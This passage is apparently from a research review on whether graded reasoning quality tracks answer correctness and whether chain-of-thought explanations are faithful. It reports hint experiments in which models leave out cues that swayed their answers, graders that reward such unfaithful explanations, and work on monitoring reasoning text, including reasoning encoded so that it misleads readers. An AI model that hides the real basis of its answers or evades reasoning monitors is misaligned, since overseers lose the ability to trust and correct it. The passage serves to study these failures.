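| Qwen3-8B | hidden | 57.8 | 34 |
| | shown | 88.0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | hidden | 43.0 | 49 |
| | shown | 18.8 | 69 |

The weaker judge accepted nearly every answer once it saw the reasoning. On a question about the woman in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns", the reasoning put the song on the wrong album and named the wrong woman, but it was consistent and confident, and weak judges accepted it. With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected many wrong answers, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose from about 9% to about 44%. Even strong judges accepted more answers when the reasoning came from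 a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers suspect that its reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong.

When questions are easy, a judge can accept nearly every answer and still be right most of the time. Qwen3-8B answered 94.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. When it judged its own answers with the reasoning shown, it accepted 99.0% of them, and its verdicts were right 94.6% of the time.

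Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the beginning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Judges apparently treat smooth, relevant prose as a sign of a correct answer.

The judges in this study gave their verdicts immediately. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models that reason before judging were more robust to every bias it tested, including a preference for longer responses. Reasoning first might help these judges too, but Tu and colleagues didn't test it.

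### Quality scores from a judge with the answer key

The Filtered Reasoning Score by Pathak and colleagues uses GPT-4o-mini to rate the most confident tenth of each model's solutions, and this judge was also given the correct answers. The physics results suggest that such a judge might base its ratings partly on whether the answer is correct.

The published figures allow a rough check, because they include accuracy on the same confident tenth. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, with each model's rank among the nine in brackets:

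| Model | Accuracy, one solution per problem | Accuracy, confident tenth | Reasoning quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 (1) | 64.5 (6) | 68.1 (7) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9 (2) | 79.3 (1) | 69.7 (6) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2 (3) | 77.1 (2) | 88.5 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.4 (7) | 49.8 (8) | 73.8 (5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9 (8) | 70.2 (3) | 79.9 (2) |

The most striking reversals are Qwen2.5-7B's fall from first to seventh and the small DeepSeek model's rise from eighth to second. Most of this change also appears in the middle column, which counts only right answers, so these two reversals reflect which solutions each model is confident in more than they reflect a difference between reasoning and accuracy.

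DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B tied for accuracy on MATH500, but across all six benchmarks their accuracy on the confident solutions was 77.1% and 49.8%, respectively. If there was a similar difference on MATH500, a judge that only checked answers would also have scored the two models differently. The judge's access to the answer is therefore more of a concern than the tie suggests.

Phi-4-Reasoning is better evidence that the score measures something other than whether the answer is correct. It was the most accurate model on the confident tenth but only sixth for quality, which wouldn't happen if the judge checked only answers. It ranked lower for quality because it often gives a short, correct solution and then repeats itself for thousands of characters. In one case it divided 249 pages by 3 days, correctly got 83, then wrote about 8,600 characters of repetition. The judge gave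 it 5 out of 5 for factuality but 1 for coherence. The low coherence score is deserved, but it doesn't mean that the argument for 83 was faulty.

To validate the judge, ten people scored 500 solutions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the judge's, and 78% were within one point of the judge's on the five-point scale. Two graders choosing scores uniformly at random would be that close 52% of the time. But the people also saw the correct answers, so some of the agreement may come from both them and the judge marking down solutions with wrong answers. Only one person scored each solution, so these scores can't show how well people agreed with each other.

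A comparison with a different kind of model, which scores individual steps, doesn't settle whether the judge grades the reasoning or the answer. On the mathematics benchmarks, the step-scoring model's ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.78 with the paper's ranking for confident solutions, but this used its score for the last step, which usually contains the answer. Comparing quality scores only among solutions with right answers would be more informative, because differences in score couldn't then come from whether the answer was right.

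### Designing a fairer test

Graders of the reasoning shouldn't see the answer key. Hiding it doesn't fully blind them, because they can still read the solution's own answer and may know or work out the right one. Yeadon and colleagues also tried showing graders one step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, slightly lower than with the whole solution, partly because a grader who judges every step has more chances to raise a false alarm.

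A practical compromise is to have graders give a verdict before they see the answer and another afterward. Graders who did this found the exact faulty step 41.8% of the time, more often than in any other condition. A study of the link between reasoning and accuracy should use the first verdict, because the second depends on the answer. It could still use the second to find errors the grader missed at first.

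A program, or someone other than the person grading the steps, should label the final answers. The label for the steps needs more detail than "good" or "bad" because, as the 24 physics solutions show, a reader will care much more about a missing argument than about a slip that the model corrected itself. Broad impressions are less helpful. In a pilot, six annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but 92% of the ratings were the same, so the researchers dropped the question.

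Studies should report agreement between graders alongside the rate expected by chance, and separately for right and wrong answers. In the physics study, among solutions with both human and model labels, the labels agreed on the final answer in 95.6% of cases but on whether there was an error in only 79.3%. If the human and model labels each marked about 45% of solutions as having errors, 79.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.58. When both labels identified a faulty step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

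The disagreements were concentrated among the solutions that matter most, the right answers with faulty reasoning. The lead author had to set the label for 16 of these 24 solutions, but for only 26 of the other 213. Even if every label is correct, the 16% rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 22%, before accounting for each question appearing three times. A more precise estimate would need many more right answers, and experts with time to check every step. In this study, 63 solutions had no human label because of a lack of resources.

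## 2023 to 2026: whether a good explanation shows how the answer was reached

Hiding the answer key from graders gives a fairer estimate of how often good explanations go with right answers, but it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe how the model reached its answers. Since 2023, researchers have tested faithfulness mainly by changing the prompt or the explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

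### A link without faithfulness

Suppose a model has to work out how many pens there are in four packs of 12. Here are four invented cases:

| What produced the answer | Explanation | Answer | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model multiplied 12 by 4 | "12 × 4 = 48" | 48 (right) | yes |
| The model recalled the answer from training | "12 × 4 = 48" | 48 (right) | no |
| The model added 12 and 4 | "12 + 4 = 16" | 16 (wrong) | yes |
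| The model copied a wrong answer from the prompt | "12 × 4 = 50" | 50 (wrong) | no |

Phi would be 1 here, because good explanations go with right answers and bad ones with wrong answers. It would also be 1 for a model that only recalled or copied its answers.

Faithfulness doesn't guarantee a link between good explanations and correct answers either. If a model guessed on every question and always wrote "I guessed", its explanations would be perfectly faithful but equally poor for right and wrong answers.

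Explanations written after the answer couldn't have influenced it, but in 2022 their factuality was often a very good guide to whether the answer was right. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that such explanations can still be faithful.

### Cues that explanations leave out

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that is known to sway the model, then see whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using solved examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The pattern made GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 more likely to choose "A" on new questions and lowered their accuracy. Lanham and colleagues, describing this result, say the explanations gave other reasons for the biased answers and never mentioned the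 pattern.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular choice, and kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. Another model then judged whether the explanation described the cue's influence rather than merely repeating the cue.

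The table shows how often it did, in per cent:

| Cue | Best ordinary model | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 13 | 47 | 68 | 59 |
| Black square beside the suggested choice | 3 | 17 | 35 | 25 |
| Long argument for one choice | 2 | 16 | 47 | 34 |

The reasoning models mentioned the cue much more often, but in most of these tests they still left it out more than half the time. When the cue was the follow-up question "Are you sure?", almost no model mentioned its effect. Leaving out the cue may sometimes have been accurate, because the models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason, while the cues typically changed 10% to 30%.

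One question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a cue, the model correctly answered "Mississippian". When the prompt said that a professor preferred "Hohokam", one response stated that Mississippian seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. Another simply claimed that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders. A reader who didn't know that this claim is false would probably find the second explanation better.

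Automatic graders can have the same preference. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses like these, and it strongly favoured those that left out the cue, for every model and cue tested. They suggest that training with such scores may have made ordinary models less faithful. The evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o stood in for the scoring models that developers use, but it shows that unfaithful explanations can get higher quality scores.

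### How much hint tests can measure

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. Claude's explanations averaged 2,064 tokens (words or parts of words) when they left out the hint and 1,439 when they mentioned it.

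The Decoder interprets the extra length as a sign of effort spent on misleading justifications. Question difficulty could be a simpler explanation for both the extra length and the missing mentions, since harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning and mentions became rarer as the questions got harder.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. According to Young, the likely reasons for the difference are that the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of mentions.

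The measured rate of mentions depends heavily on the judge's standard. On the same 10,276 responses, one automatic method found mentions in 69.7% and another in 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single published percentage unless they also know the rule for counting mentions.

More accurate models tended to mention hints more often. Across Young's 12 models, the correlation between accuracy without hints and the rate of mentions is about 0.69, calculated from the published tables. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think is the clearest exception, with a fairly low accuracy of 73.3% but the third-highest rate of mentions, 81.0%. Young found no consistent relationship between the length of a model's reasoning and its rate of mentions. That comparison is between different models, so it doesn't contradict the result for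 Claude.

Readers are also more likely to find a mention of the hint in a model's reasoning trace than in its final response. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so these rates describe only mistakes, and the rates for right answers could be quite different. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that is typical, a helpful hint could often lead a model to a right answer with a sound explanation that leaves out the hint.

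A prompt can also influence a model without a planted hint. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models judged machine learning research designs, and their correct choices usually came with the right rationale. But even when they chose correctly in both orders, several models, especially Anthropic's Opus models, were less confident and reasoned at greater length when the original design came second.

### Changing the explanation itself

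Hint tests look for what is missing from an explanation. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the text that is there affects the answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 explanations per question, which averaged four sentences. They then made four kinds of change:

- cut the explanation off after each sentence and asked for the answer
- put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there
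- replaced the whole explanation with dots
- had a model that couldn't see the question reword the explanation

Replacing the explanation with dots didn't raise accuracy above the level without an explanation, so the extra computation alone doesn't account for the benefit of written steps. Rewording the explanations made little difference to accuracy on almost every task, which suggests that the benefit came from their content and not from information hidden in their exact phrasing.

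The table shows accuracy in per cent and the effect of cutting or damaging the explanation. The effect is roughly the share of cases in which the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers altered the explanation.

| Task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
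| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Explanations had the least effect on the tasks where the model was most accurate. Giving an explanation changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Nearly all of the science answers would have been the same without an explanation, but a reader who saw mostly sound explanations and right answers could easily assume that the explanations produced the answers.

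How much explanations changed the answers wasn't closely related to how much they raised accuracy. On LogiQA, explanations changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, presumably because almost as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, though. On an easy problem, the model might work out the answer internally by the same steps it then writes down. The fixed choices can also hide an effect. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of a made-up population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model followed the mistake to 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

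Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest available answer, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had picked 6%, its answer would not have changed, and the test would have counted the explanation as having no effect even though the model had followed it to the wrong number.

On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing an explanation more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Models smaller than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from explanations. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, explanations changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the problem was easier. The results fit the idea that a model depends on written steps when it is capable enough to use them but not yet able to solve the problem without them.

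### Influence without mention

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer, so leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation false.

They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the same explanations. In many settings, replacing the explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and the highest rate was 60%. Another test made the model unlearn one step of the explanation at a time. For every dataset and hint, this changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer for at least half of the explanations that could be tested.

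These tests show that an explanation influenced the answer, but not whether it describes what else did. The false claim about the Hohokam could finally tip a model towards that choice, and a reader would still not know about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question to see whether a mention would eventually appear. If n responses switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that k randomly chosen responses include at least one mention is

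faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. This sounds high, but a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its responses would do about as well, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. A person who reads a single response would usually find no mention.

They argue that the measure's steady rise with k fits incomplete explanations but not "randomly occurring faithfulness". But the measure can never fall as k grows, so a rise doesn't favour either account. They note that the measure stayed nearly flat for metadata and black-square hints, but a very low rate of random mentions would also give a nearly flat result.

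Their strongest evidence comes from mixing questions and explanations. They measured the probability of the hinted answer with the original question and explanation, then changed one of the two:

- direct effect: the increase from adding the hint to the question but keeping the original explanation
- indirect effect: the increase from keeping the original question but using the explanation written under the hint

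For example, suppose the probability starts at 5%. If it rises to 25% when only the question contains the hint, the direct effect is 20 points. If it rises to 45% when only the explanation changes, the indirect effect is 40 points, so much of the hint's effect can come through the explanation alone.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect, which acts through the explanation, was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the explanations never mentioned the hint. It was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. Metadata hints, which state the answer outright, mostly acted directly, while black squares mostly acted through the explanation. This is good evidence that explanations sometimes influence the answer.

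The paper's automatic judge for detecting mentions was weak. It matched the researchers' labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures describe the same labels, about 16% of the explanations contained a mention, so always answering "no mention" would have matched about 84% of the labels. The researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on explanations without any of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

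### When the answer line does the work

Many explanations end with a line such as "The answer is 48", so an experiment that damages or replaces the explanation may only show that the model copies this line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested this by varying the steps and the answer line separately. The models read a GSM8K problem with a worked solution and then gave an answer.

Each condition had 300 problems for Qwen2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B. The examples below are invented, and the last two columns give accuracy in per cent.

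| Steps | Answer line | Example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | "12 × 4 = 48. The answer is 48." | 100 | 100 |
| wrong | right | "12 ÷ 4 = 3. The answer is 48." | 95 | 98.7 |
| right | wrong | "12 × 4 = 48. The answer is 50." | 40 | 35.3 |
| wrong | wrong | "12 ÷ 4 = 3. The answer is 50." | 2 | 4.7 |

Wrong steps had little effect on accuracy when the answer line was correct. When the answer line was wrong, correct steps didn't prevent most of the errors, but they raised the smaller model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. Garcia's statement that the reasoning changes accuracy by only about 1 to 5 points therefore applies only when the answer line is right.

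Removing the answer line also changed the result of a standard corruption test. Damaging the last third of a solution lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 points when the line was present and by 4 points when it was removed. Garcia calls this a 19-fold reduction on 300 matched problems, but the same 76-point drop appears in a table that covers only 100. The difference is large either way, and a researcher who left the line in might conclude that the last steps contain the crucial reasoning.

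The problem affects some earlier tests more than others. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced an explanation with dots, they also removed any answer stated in it, and when they moved an explanation to a prompt without the hint, they moved the stated answer with it. Part of their indirect effect could therefore come from the model copying that answer. Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes is less affected, because the model wrote the rest of the explanation itself, including a new conclusion.

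Garcia's result may not apply to the strongest current models. In a related test with correct steps and a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B got none of 200 problems right, but Qwen2.5-32B got 94 of 100 right and followed the wrong line on only one. Most of the solutions also came from the dataset rather than the model being tested, so the tests show how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses its own steps while writing them. When Garcia checked models during writing, fewer than 5% of the answers were settled early.

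### A partial record or a working memory

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning text, even if incomplete, can be useful to monitor for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Their case is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, because a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text, as with Nye and colleagues' scratchpads. They also expect people to be able to understand this text by default, since models learn from human language.

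*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Emmons and colleagues as evidence that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation when tasks are hard enough. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that the explanations mattered most on algebra and longer additions. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning without needing to. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on hard tasks, some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

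Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, think it is a mistake to read a model's written reasoning as an explanation. They compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The person would write whatever helps with the next round. An observer might see useful results on the board without learning how the person got them, or might misread words that the person was using as a private code.

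They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could use the first five to calculate the sixth as

1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42

Another program could use a different rule and multiply 14 by 3. Both would leave the same list, so the list doesn't show which rule a program used. A third program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which the program could use but which would mislead a person.

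The example shows what is possible but doesn't show how language models usually behave. A grader would mark the shifted numbers as faulty steps before a right answer, but a code hidden in the choice of words could look like good reasoning. In one model from 2023, the rewording test found no sign that accuracy depended on such a code. Levy and colleagues also think that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words roughly as people do, which is close to what Korbak and colleagues assume.

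The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. If a model can't solve a long problem without writing, and its intermediate results are correct and build on one another, it probably does much of the calculation in the text. The text may still not show how the model got from one result to the next, or why it chose that approach. If the model can solve the problem without writing, even a flawless explanation is much weaker evidence of how it found the answer.

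Training can also change how informative the text is. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could make the text a less faithful guide to its decisions. Methods like the rubric-based rewards that Mang and colleagues used to reduce faulty steps in mathematics carry this risk. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people and programs can monitor it through its reasoning text.
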